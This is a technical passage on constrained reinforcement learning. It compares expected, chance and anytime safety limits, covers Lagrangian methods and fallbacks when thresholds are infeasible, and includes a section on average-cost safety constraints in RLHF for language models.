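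The cheap plan also seems to conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that a constrained problem can have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) replies that the rest of the plan is still optimal at each state the agent can reach, but for a problem with a modified constraint.

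In the example above, the expensive plan on branch 2 contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 to the overall success probability, which meets the whole requirement. The modified threshold on branch 1 is therefore 0, and the cheap plan is correct. If the plan on branch 2 succeeded only 60% of the time, branch 1 would need a success probability of at least 0.6, and the cheap plan would fall short. An algorithm that works on one state at a time can't find the right choice on branch 1 because that choice depends on a branch the agent can no longer reach. With this reply, the principle holds, but a designer who objects to a 50% failure rate on branch 1 will not be satisfied.

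*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives a more troubling case, in which the agent can't see the true state and has to work with probabilities. A rover must drive through one of two tunnels, A or B. Driving over rocks damages its wheels, at a cost of 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. The expected cost of tunnel A is therefore 8 if the sensor detects rocks and 2 if it doesn't.

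The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that ignores the sensor and always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5. In a simplified version of the problem, this policy earns 12, while choosing tunnel B at the start earns 10, so always taking tunnel A is the solution to the constrained problem. In half the runs, the rover drives into a tunnel that is probably rocky, even though the other tunnel would have kept it within budget. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They stress that the problem formulation causes it, whichever algorithm is used, and that it also affects deterministic policies.

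Replanning after each reading is not a good remedy. The rover would avoid tunnel A after a bad reading, but it would have done better to choose tunnel B from the start. In an experiment on this problem, a planner that kept replanning earned 6.12 on average.

Their remedy is a recursive constraint. At every point that the policy can reach, it must satisfy

W_t + γ^t V_C ≤ d,

where W_t is the expected discounted cost of the actions so far and V_C is the expected cost still to come. After a reading of "rocks", tunnel A would bring the total to 8, so the constraint forbids it. A plain every-state limit would allow a fresh budget of 5 in each state, however much the agent had already spent.

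A recursive constraint can also recover DI in Space Traders. Suppose the cost is the probability of failure, the budget is 0.12, and 0.1 is charged whenever the ship takes a Direct leg. A ship that took Direct on the way out has 0.02 left at B, so it must take Indirect home. A ship that took Indirect out has the full 0.12 and can take Direct home. At A, the agent then compares −14.5 with −19.9 and chooses DI. This works only because the cost is charged when the ship takes the risk, whether or not it fails. If only ships that failed were charged, every ship at B would have its full budget left, and Direct would again look acceptable.

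Ho and colleagues compared their algorithm with an established method for start-state limits. They counted a violation whenever a run exceeded its budget under the recursive measure. Their algorithm had no violations on any problem. The table shows the tradeoff for three of the problems.

| Problem | Violation rate, start-state method | Reward, start-state method | Reward, recursive constraints |
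|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Larger cave with three tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Rock sampling, smallest version | 51% | 10.43 | 6.52 |

On these three problems, the recursive algorithm matched an unconstrained planner when the budget was too large to matter, so the constraint probably accounts for most of the lost reward. On two others, the algorithm did worse than the unconstrained planner even with a huge budget. The gaps on those two problems are poor evidence of the constraint's effect, because the algorithm itself caused part of them.

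### What an every-state limit costs

Besides lowering the task return, an every-state limit can be impossible to meet. In Szepesvári's example, if the threshold is raised from 0 to 0.1, no policy meets the every-state limit, because the best safety return from the left state is 0. The start-state limit with β = 0.6 is still feasible, since staying left with probability 0.5 meets it exactly, with a task return of 0.7. A single bad state is enough to make an every-state limit infeasible, even if the agent hardly ever enters it. Applying the limit only in states that the policy can reach, as Ho and colleagues do, prevents unreachable states from making the problem infeasible, but it does not help with a bad state that the agent sometimes can't avoid.

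A start-state limit makes sense when safety in one episode can fairly offset harm in another and the designer knows where episodes will begin. Lost parcels across a delivery fleet are a plausible case. Lee and colleagues have in mind autonomous driving, which requires a bound on the probability of a hazard in every state. A car may have to take over from almost any position on the road, and its passengers gain nothing from the low risk of other trips. For such an agent, the every-state limit is the better first choice, but the designer should first check that some policy can meet it.

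## Limiting the average or limiting each episode

A limit on expected cost constrains the average over many episodes, whether it applies at the start or in every state. Suppose the limit is 25. A steady policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, while an erratic policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 250 in the other 10%. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both meet the limit, and a CMDP or a thresholded lexicographic order would choose between them by task return alone, even though the erratic policy's cost is ten times the limit in one episode out of ten.

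The average can be within the limit even when most episodes exceed it. In Space Traders, DI takes 14.5 time units on average, which satisfies the time limit of 15 from the earlier example with two limits. But every successful trip takes 16, so nine trips in ten exceed the limit, and the average is under 15 only because the rest fail early.

### Two places to clip

Let G be the safety return of a single episode, so that J_S = E[G]. The thresholded order averages first and then clips, which gives min(E[G], τ). A designer could also clip each episode's return and then average, which gives E[min(G, τ)]. With a budget of 25, τ = −25, and the two policies compare as follows:

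| Policy | min(E[G], τ) | E[min(G, τ)] | Probability that G ≥ τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −25 | −25 | 1 |
| Erratic | −25 | −47.5 | 0.9 |

The −47.5 is 0.9 × (−25) + 0.1 × (−250). An episode with zero cost counts as if its cost were 25, so low-cost episodes can't offset high-cost ones.

Clipping after averaging gives the ordinary CMDP whenever the threshold is feasible. Clipping before averaging gives something stricter, because

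E[min(G, τ)] = τ − E[max(τ − G, 0)].

The last term is the expected shortfall, the average amount by which episodes miss the threshold, counting those that meet it as zero. For the erratic policy, it is 0.1 × 225 = 22.5. The clipped average reaches τ only if the expected shortfall is zero, which requires episodes to meet the threshold with probability 1. If no policy can do that, the order ranks policies by expected shortfall and uses task return only to break ties.

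Clipping each episode's return at 0.88 before averaging changes which policy ranks first in Space Traders. A success then counts as 0.88 and a failure as 0, so every policy scores 0.88 × J_S. II scores 0.88 and DI scores 0.792, so II ranks first, as it does in the strict order, and the threshold no longer gives the designer the intended slack. A programmer who clips recorded returns before averaging them would make this change unintentionally.

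One way to regain some flexibility is to add a second limit, on how far episodes go over budget. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues subtract a penalty only in episodes that go over budget, equal to a weight λ times the excess. They prove that the best policy under this penalty also solves a constrained problem with some limit β on the expected excess. They also prove that β is at most the task return lost by keeping every episode within budget, divided by λ. If that loss is 50 and λ is 10, the expected excess is at most 5. The bound holds because a policy with a larger expected excess would lose more to penalties than it could gain in task return.

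Jiang and colleagues call this a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR, also called "expected shortfall" in finance, usually means the average cost in the worst few percent of episodes. For the erratic policy, the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes is 250, while the expected excess over 25 is 22.5, so a designer should check which quantity a given algorithm limits.

A third option is to maximize the probability that an episode meets the threshold, regardless of how far other episodes miss it. A policy with a cost of 26 in every episode has an expected shortfall of only 1, compared with 22.5 for the erratic policy. But it never meets the threshold, while the erratic policy does so in 90% of episodes. Expected shortfall is the better measure when harm grows with the excess, as with pollution, and probability is better when any excess is equally bad, as when a drone's battery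 runs out in flight.

A lexicographic order can also clip this probability at 1 − δ. All policies that exceed the budget in at most a fraction δ of episodes then tie, and task return decides among them. The matching constrained problem has a chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ, where C = −G is the cost of one episode. The equivalence proved earlier covers this case. The erratic policy satisfies the constraint with δ = 0.1 but not with δ = 0.05. The original Space Traders problem is already of this kind, since its J_S is the probability of success.

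### Four limits and their relations

| Limit | Requirement | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | E[C] ≤ 25 | meets it | meets it |
| Chance, δ = 0.05 | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05 | meets it | fails |
| Almost-sure | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | meets it | fails |
| Anytime | With probability 1, the running total never exceeds 25 | meets it if no cost is negative | fails |

The anytime limit differs from the almost-sure limit only if some costs are negative. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car, where burning fuel is a cost and refueling is a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 liters and a plan burns 60 before buying 30. The final total is 30, which satisfies the almost-sure limit, but the car runs out of fuel before it refuels.

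An anytime limit implies the almost-sure limit, which implies both the expected limit and the chance limit. Neither of the last two implies the other. The erratic policy meets the expected limit but fails the chance limit. A policy with a cost of 20 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest meets the chance limit, because only 1% of episodes go over, but its average of 29.8 fails the expected limit.

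Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, claim a further relation, that limits on single steps are more general than limits on totals. According to two of their theorems, a designer can rewrite a limit on the expected total as limits on the expected cost of each step, and an almost-sure limit on the total as an almost-sure limit on each step. Both proofs use the remaining budget η. It starts at d, and each step's cost reduces it:

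η_{t+1} = η_t − c_t.

With discounting, they also divide by the discount factor. If no cost is negative, the total cost stays within d exactly when each step's cost is at most the remaining budget.

The argument is correct up to this point. The proofs then use η_t as the limit for step t, although the survey defines these limits as fixed numbers. In the almost-sure case η_t depends on the cost the agent has already incurred, and in the expected case its average depends on the policy. Fixed numbers can't replace it. For example, if two steps can each cost 0 or 1 and the total budget is 1, the budget allows a cost of 1 at either step but not both. The limit at each step must therefore allow a cost of 1, but then the agent can incur that cost at both steps, for a total of 2. This is a counterexample to both theorems.

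The almost-sure claim does hold if each step's limit may depend on the remaining budget. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) had set up the problem that way, with an agent that learns each step's limit only on reaching that step. A designer can therefore replace a limit on the total with limits on single steps, but the agent has to track how much of the budget it has used.

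### Reaching a probability through an average

Many algorithms accept only expected limits. A designer who wants a chance constraint can still use one of them by choosing a much smaller budget. Suppose costs are never negative and the chance of exceeding 25 must stay below 5%. Episodes that cost more than 25 contribute more than 25 × P(C > 25) to the average, and the other episodes can't reduce it. So

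P(C > 25) ≤ E[C] / 25.

By Markov's inequality, an expected cost of at most 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 is enough. In general, the converted budget is δ × d, and the matching lexicographic threshold is −δ × d.

The conversion is safe, but it rules out acceptable policies such as the steady one, which never exceeds 25 but has an expected cost 20 times the converted budget. A designer who knows only the average can't do better, because a policy that costs slightly more than 25 in 5% of episodes and nothing otherwise has an average only just above 1.25. A designer who also knows the variance can use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a cost at least t above the mean by σ²/(σ² + t²), where σ is the standard deviation. For a policy with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2, the chance of reaching 25 is at most 4/(4 + 81), or 4.7%. That policy meets the 5% limit with an average cost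 almost 13 times what Markov's inequality allows.

The same idea works for a robot that must stay out of unsafe states. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's cost, any unsafe episode has a cost of at least 1, so the probability of an unsafe episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this bound for a third theorem, and here the argument is sound. They state the theorem with a separate limit for each step, which also works if those limits add up to no more than the allowed probability.

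Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, calculate how much tighter the average has to be. With 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the robot must be safe 99.95% of the time on average. An average of 95% would not be enough, because a robot could meet it while spending five steps of every episode in unsafe states, and so never complete a safe episode.

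This conversion is stricter than necessary when unsafe steps come in clusters. If a robot falls in 1% of episodes and then lies on the ground for 50 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. That is ten times the limit of 0.05, although only 1% of episodes are unsafe. Counting only the first unsafe step would make the expected cost equal to the probability of an unsafe episode, but the state must then record whether the robot has already been unsafe.

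In practice, a looser bound may be easier to learn from. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended an algorithm to handle chance constraints directly and trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. The direct constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because it rarely gives feedback. For their experiments, they went back to an expected cost on unsafe steps, with a bonus for staying well away from the boundary.

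They also discounted the cost, which weakens the guarantee because late failures count for less. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula would multiply the permitted failure probability by about 30, so a 1% target would guarantee only that the failure probability is at most about 30%. They give a tighter limit that corrects for this but makes the robots more cautious. The bounds are loose in any case, and the robots were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

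### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A per-episode limit requires the agent to keep track of its accumulated cost. Suppose the first half of a job costs 5 or 20 at random, and the agent can do the second half by a fast method that costs 10 or a slow one that costs nothing. The limit is 25 per episode. An agent that knows the running total can use the fast method whenever the first half cost 5, but one that ignores past costs must always use the slow method, because 20 + 10 exceeds the limit.

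McMahan and Zhu prove that the running total is all the extra memory the agent needs. Their method treats each pair of a state and a running total as a single new state:

1. Begin with the starting state and a total of zero.
2. From each pair reached so far, allow only actions that can't take the total over the budget, and list the pairs they lead to.
3. Plan on the resulting MDP with any standard method.

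The new problem has no constraint because the forbidden actions have been removed. Some pairs may be dead ends, where every action risks going over the budget, and the planner avoids any action that could lead to one. Each episode has its own budget, so the agent no longer needs to know what would have happened on other branches, which was the difficulty with start-state limits. Randomizing doesn't help, for reasons covered under the choice between deterministic and randomized policies.

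A chance constraint still limits an average over episodes, but including the running total in the state makes it an ordinary constraint on expected cost. The designer assigns a cost of 1 when the total first exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of a violation, and the constraint limits it to δ. If there are finitely many possible totals and policies can be randomized, a linear program can solve the problem on the larger state space. The expected shortfall also becomes an ordinary expected cost if the designer sets the cost to the amount over budget.

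Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use this idea when the transition probabilities are unknown and the policy must be deterministic. They work backward from the end of the episode, calculating the probability of a violation from each combination of state, remaining budget and time. They round the starting budget down and each cost up to keep the number of budgets finite. The rounding makes the test safe, but it can reject good policies whose cost is close to the limit, and it would reject the steady policy, which spends exactly 25.

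Their main result is that chance constraints need not require many more samples than limits on the average. When each action has only a few possible outcomes, the number of samples needed matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors. But they assume that the designer already has a planner that can find the best deterministic policy under the constraint, and they don't claim that such a planner can be fast, so the computation may be impractical even when the amount of data is manageable.

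### The cost in computation

The size of the new problem depends on how many running totals are possible. If costs are non-negative whole numbers, a budget of 25 allows at most 26 totals, so 1,000 states become at most 26,000 pairs of state and total. Costs with two decimal places allow up to 2,501 totals. With arbitrary costs, every combination of past choices can have its own total, so fifteen yes-or-no choices can produce 32,768 totals, and each further choice can double that number.

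McMahan and Zhu show that no exact method is likely to avoid this growth in every case. Their argument uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. They treat it as a planning problem in which the agent takes or leaves one item at each step. The reward is the item's value, the cost is its weight, and the budget is the bag's capacity. Knapsack is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. Planning under an anytime limit is therefore also NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard. Planning under an expected limit, by contrast, can be solved as a linear program over the original states.

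The hard cases need costs with many digits, and rounding makes them manageable. Suppose there are 100 steps, the budget is 25, and the planner rounds each cost down to a multiple of 0.01. It underestimates the total cost by at most 1, so the resulting policy gets at least as much return as the best policy for a budget of 25, and its total cost never exceeds 26. If the total must never exceed 25, the designer can plan with a budget of 24. This may sacrifice a lot of task return, because under an anytime limit the best return can drop suddenly as the budget shrinks. For example, if the steady policy is the only one that does the task, a budget of 24 rules it out.

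In McMahan and Zhu's tests on knapsack-like problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while a version that could exceed the budget by 10% handled 100 steps in two seconds. The budget in the 100-step test was too large to restrict any policy, so the result measures only speed. In a separate test with smaller budgets, the version that may overspend and one that stays within budget had similar returns, so rounding reduced the return only slightly there.

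### Average safety in language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Each answer is an episode, and the prompt is its starting state. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) treats this as a CMDP. One learned model scores how helpful an answer is, and another scores its harm as a cost, where a cost above zero means the answer is unsafe. Safe RLHF aims to maximize expected helpfulness, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, while keeping the expected cost at or below zero.

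Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that very safe answers can offset unsafe ones, which they call "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets its limit, although the second answer is unsafe. Markov's inequality doesn't apply because costs can be negative, so even a very low average doesn't by itself bound the share of unsafe answers. A separate limit on the average for each prompt would stop safe answers to one prompt from offsetting unsafe answers to another, but the model could still occasionally answer a prompt unsafely.

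The training method adds to the problem. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that Safe RLHF trains the model to maximize helpfulness minus λ times the cost, where λ changes during training. For a given λ, lowering a safe answer's cost from −10 to −15 raises this objective as much as lowering an unsafe answer's cost from 5 to 0. The model can therefore meet its limit by making harmless answers more cautious.

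Peng and colleagues replace the cost with max(cost, 0), so that a safe answer earns no extra credit for being even safer. This is the same as clipping each episode's safety return at τ = 0 before averaging. They tested their method, RePO, on two small models:

| Base model | Method | Average cost (limit 0) | Unsafe by the cost model | Unsafe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
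| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

Both Safe RLHF models are far inside their limit on average, yet one still gives unsafe answers to almost a quarter of prompts. RePO reduces the share of unsafe answers by more than half in both cases and scores higher on helpfulness. Its average cost is also lower, so clipping may not explain the whole improvement. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO has almost the same average cost and share of unsafe answers as Safe RLHF has on Alpaca-7B. The Alpaca-7B comparison is better evidence for clipping because the two methods' average costs are close there. Any of these limits is only as reliable as the model that measures the cost. The GPT-4 figures are a reason for caution about this, although they come mostly from other prompts.

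*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the limit on average cost. The probability refers to the training procedure, so a designer can be 95% confident that the average cost is below zero and still have a model that gives unsafe answers 10% of the time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

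*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. Ideally, the new model would exceed every cost level no more often than the reference does, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Its share of unsafe answers would then be no larger than the reference's, although the reference's share might already be too high. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way gave less harmful answers than models trained with Safe RLHF and remained competitive on helpfulness.

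But the constraint they train with is weaker than dominance. It compares the two models' costs in order from lowest to highest, adds up the improvements, and requires the sum to reach a set amount. Places where the new model is worse count as zero. Suppose the reference model's cost is 0 in 90% of answers and 10 in the rest, and the new model's is −5 in 90% and 100 in the rest. The improvements add up to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the new model would pass a requirement of 4, even though its worst answers are far worse and its average cost has risen from 1 to 5.5. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version that puts more weight on the highest costs, which this model would fail if all the weight were on the worst 10%.

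For single answers, the designer can write a chance constraint more directly by setting the cost to 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The expected cost is then the share of unsafe answers, so an ordinary expected limit of 0.01 allows at most 1% of answers to be unsafe. The agent doesn't need a running total because the cost arrives once, at the end of the answer. Training may be harder because the cost stays at 1 when an unsafe answer becomes less harmful. Confirming that the share is very small also takes a large number of test answers.

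## What to do when no policy meets the threshold

A designer can set any of these limits tighter than the environment allows. For example, on the Space Traders map with the outward Indirect route closed, the highest success probability any policy can achieve is 0.90, so no policy meets a threshold of τ = 0.95. The CMDP then has no solution, while the thresholded lexicographic order selects DI, the safest policy.

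### Testing feasibility first

With a single limit, the designer can test whether any policy meets the threshold τ by solving an ordinary MDP whose only reward is the safety reward. The threshold is feasible exactly when the maximum, m, is at least τ. Szepesvári points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that this takes polynomial time. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the answer is the same whether or not the agent may randomize. For a chance constraint, the designer instead maximizes the probability of staying within budget.

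Multiple thresholds need a joint test, because each may be achievable separately even if no policy meets them all. If the agent may randomize and all the returns share a discount factor, the test is a linear feasibility problem of finding visit frequencies that are consistent with the MDP and meet every threshold.

If the policy must be deterministic, the joint test is NP-hard with as few as two limits. Szepesvári shows this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip on a map of N towns and one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. Towns become states, roads become actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves its home town. An agent that gets home every N steps has a return of 1/(1 − γ^N), and no other timing gives that return. One limit requires at least this return and the other at most this return, so some deterministic policy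 meets both if and only if such a round trip exists.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer has to train a policy for safety alone and measure how safe it is. A policy that meets τ proves the threshold feasible, apart from sampling error, but one that falls short is only weak evidence that the threshold is infeasible. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, limited the average motor torque of several simulated robots to 25%. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, their algorithm finished at 26.7%, but training with a fixed penalty reached 13.9%, so the limit was feasible.

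### The growing multiplier

A Lagrangian method trains the agent to maximize J_R + λ(J_S − τ) and adjusts the multiplier λ as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(τ − J_S)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the current policy violates the limit and falls otherwise, as in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026). If no policy meets the threshold, τ − J_S is always at least τ − m, so λ grows forever. Guarantees for such methods therefore tend to assume a finite optimal multiplier. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), for example, proves that its method gives a feasible policy from any starting state where the optimal multiplier is finite.

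In a finite MDP, the growth eventually leads to the right fallback. Let π* be a maximum-safety policy and π a less safe one. π* has the higher combined return when

λ > (J_R(π) − J_R(π*)) / (m − J_S(π)).

There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest of these ratios is finite. Once λ exceeds it, the best policies are those with the highest task return among policies with J_S = m, which are also the best under the lexicographic order.

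On the map with the closed route, suppose τ = 0.95, η = 10 and λ starts at 0. If the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ, training goes as follows:

| Updates so far | λ | Best policy | J_S | Rise in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 0 to 66.0 | TT | 0.7225 | 2.275 |
| 30 to 81 | 68.25 to 119.25 | TI | 0.85 | 1 |
| 82 onward | 120.25 and rising | DI | 0.90 | 0.5 |

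DI is the best policy from update 82 onward, although λ never settles.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives a related result for agents that can enter a dead end, a state from which they can't reach the goal. If the penalty for a dead end is above some finite level, the policy with the lowest expected cost also has the highest probability of reaching the goal. In the paper's example, a risky action costs 1 and fails half the time, while a sure action costs 3. A penalty of 4 makes their expected costs equal, and any smaller penalty gives the risky action the lower expected cost.

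They know of no principled way to choose the penalty but report that it is usually easy to guess. A value of 500 worked on all 21 of their test problems, and solving the penalized version was at least ten times faster than solving the lexicographic one. (Their theorem also states that the two versions have identical optimal policies. This can fail when policies tie on the probability of success, because the lexicographic version counts only the cost of successful runs and the penalized version also counts the cost of failed ones.)

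### Why training may stop short

The required multiplier can be very large. Suppose an agent has only two policies. Cautious has J_S = 0.950 and J_R = 0, while Productive has J_S = 0.949 and J_R = 100. Cautious has the higher combined return only when the multiplier λ exceeds 100/0.001 = 100,000. With τ = 0.96 and η = 10, Productive's shortfall of 0.011 raises λ by 0.11 per update, so the agent switches to Cautious only after about 909,000 updates, and a designer who stops training earlier gets Productive.

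A multiplier that keeps growing suggests that the threshold is infeasible, but doesn't prove it. With τ = 0.950, Cautious meets the threshold exactly and Productive falls short by only 0.001, so λ takes ten million updates to reach 100,000.

Many implementations also cap λ. Tessler and colleagues keep it between 0 and a maximum, λ_max. They prove that their method reaches a feasible policy if every local minimum of the expected cost is feasible, an assumption that can't hold when no feasible policy exists. When the assumption fails, they write, the constraint only discourages costly behavior, and λ_max sets how strongly. A cap of 100 on the closed-route map would leave the agent with TI, which succeeds 85% of the time, even though DI succeeds 90%. The designer would in effect be using a weighted sum, with a weight chosen to keep training stable.

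Removing the cap can cause other problems. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) warns that large values or swings can destabilize actor-critic methods, which train a policy together with an estimate of its value. It therefore rescales the two rewards so that their combination stays bounded, for example by giving the safety reward weight λ/(1 + λ) and the task reward weight 1/(1 + λ). But if λ keeps growing, the weight on the task reward shrinks toward zero, and the agent may no longer learn which of several equally safe policies does the task best.

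A large penalty can also fail to reduce the constrained quantity. When Tessler and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with a fixed penalty of 100, it used 30.5% torque, up from 28.6% with no penalty, and its reward fell from 617 to 119. Their adaptive method reached 24.3% on the same robot, so a policy with lower torque existed.

Other algorithms change the policy update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) looks for a small change to the policy that satisfies the limit. If it finds none, it takes a recovery step that reduces the violation and ignores the task reward. This step is meant for a policy that has exceeded a limit it could meet. When no policy can meet the limit, repeated recovery steps would push toward the safest policy but would not use task return to choose between equally safe policies. *CSPO* (2026) also deals with policies that start over the limit, where standard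 Lagrangian updates may overshoot and oscillate. It scales each correction by how sensitive the constraint is to a change in the policy.

### A fallback or an error report

If the agent in the two-policy example can't mix its policies, the two formulations give these results:

| Threshold | CMDP | Thresholded lexicographic order | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ ≤ 0.949 | Productive | Productive | 100 |
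| 0.949 < τ ≤ 0.950 | Cautious | Cautious | 0 |
| τ > 0.950 | no solution | Cautious | 0 under the lexicographic order |

Raising the threshold from 0.949 to 0.950 lowers the best return from 100 to 0 under both formulations. People often object that lexicographic orders can lose all the return for a tiny gain in safety, and here the same happens in a CMDP with a feasible threshold.

The two methods differ only for thresholds above 0.950. If a designer sets the threshold at 0.96, the lexicographic agent follows Cautious, which misses the threshold, does no useful work, and is only 0.001 safer than Productive. Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm a failure causes. If each failure kills someone, Cautious saves one life per thousand episodes on average. If each failure loses a parcel, the designer would almost certainly prefer Productive. With a CMDP, the designer can still make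 this choice, whereas the lexicographic order fixes it in advance.

A defined fallback is most useful after deployment. A delivery robot already on the road when a street closes still has to act, and a result of "no solution" gives it no action to take.

Before deployment, an error report is more useful than a policy that misses the threshold, because an infeasible threshold often means that the designer has misjudged the environment, left out a safe action or written a cost function that penalizes something unavoidable. A lexicographic algorithm can return a policy without indicating that it misses the threshold, and in practice so can many constrained learning algorithms. A linear programming solver reports that the problem is infeasible, but a Lagrangian method returns its latest policy when training time runs out.

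The designer can run the feasibility test during development, treat a failure as an error, and keep the lexicographic fallback for changes that occur later. The deployed system should record the shortfall, τ − m, whenever it uses the fallback. The fallback can also include some slack, so that it doesn't give up much of the second objective for a tiny gain in the first. In the two-policy example, a fallback threshold of m − 0.001 would select Productive.

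### When several limits conflict

With several limits, the lexicographic fallback also depends on their ranking. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa write in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if no policy meets every limit, their method satisfies as many as it can in order of priority. The method counts from the top of the ranking and stops at the first limit that can't be met, so the chosen policy may meet fewer limits in total than another would.

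Suppose a warehouse robot has two possible policies and three limits:

| Policy | Collisions (limit 1%) | Damaged parcels (limit 5%) | Late deliveries (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.9% | 6% | 30% |
| Standard | 1.1% | 4% | 8% |

If collisions rank first, the robot uses Slow, which meets one of the three limits. If damage or lateness ranks first, it uses Standard, which meets two. The series of CMDPs described earlier gives the same results. A designer who expected some policy to meet all the limits may have given little thought to their order.

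Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's method applies the fallback state by state. The agent considers the limits in ranked order. If no action that meets the higher-ranked limits also meets the next one, the agent takes whichever of those actions has the lowest expected cost on that next limit. It ignores lower-ranked limits and the task for that step. In states where some action meets every limit, the agent goes back to the task. The method trains a separate network for each cost, so a designer who finds the limits infeasible can change them without retraining.

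Minimizing the total violation doesn't require a ranking. Slow exceeds its limits by 1 + 20 = 21 percentage points and Standard by 0.1, so Standard is better by this measure. But a point of collisions is probably much worse than a point of late deliveries, so the designer still has to choose weights. Slow would be better if each point of collisions counted more than 210 times as much as a point of damage or lateness. With one limit, minimizing the violation is the same as maximizing J_S, and the designer still needs the task return to break ties.

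### Relaxing the limit at a price

Another approach is to let the algorithm loosen the threshold and pay for doing so. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat the relaxation as something to optimize along with the policy. For a single safety threshold, the problem is to

maximize J_R(π) − h(u) subject to J_S(π) ≥ τ − u,

where u is the relaxation and h(u) is its price. The algorithm relaxes the threshold as long as the extra task return is worth more than the extra price.

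With τ = 0.95 on the closed-route map, the threshold must drop by at least 0.05. Below 0.90, the agent can gain task return by sometimes replacing Direct with Teleport on the way out, at the rate of 120 time units per unit of J_S found earlier for DI and TI. Suppose the price is h(u) = αu², so that the price of a little more relaxation is 2αu per unit. The choice of α then decides the result:

| α | Marginal price at u = 0.05 | Best policy | J_S | J_R |
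|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | DI | 0.90 | −14.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | Direct out 80% of the time and Teleport 20%, Indirect home | 0.89 | −13.3 |
| 500 | 50 | TI | 0.85 | −8.5 |

When the marginal penalty at u = 0.05 is above 120, the agent relaxes the constraint only as far as it must, which gives the lexicographic fallback. In the two-policy example, the corresponding figure is 100,000 per unit of safety, so the agent would select Productive under almost any ordinary penalty.

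This method can always relax the limit further, so some policy satisfies the relaxed limit with room to spare. Ding and colleagues prove that the optimal multiplier is then bounded even if the original limit is infeasible, which is an advantage over an ordinary Lagrangian method.

In one test of an algorithm that relaxes its requirements, a simulated robot had to spend a minimum amount of time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third. The minimum times were impossible to meet. Without relaxation, the algorithm produced a policy that never monitored the third area, while the relaxed version divided its time among all three and earned more reward. The extra reward came from loosening the requirements, so the result doesn't show that relaxation is a better response. If the two minimum times had absolute priority, abandoning the third area would be correct.

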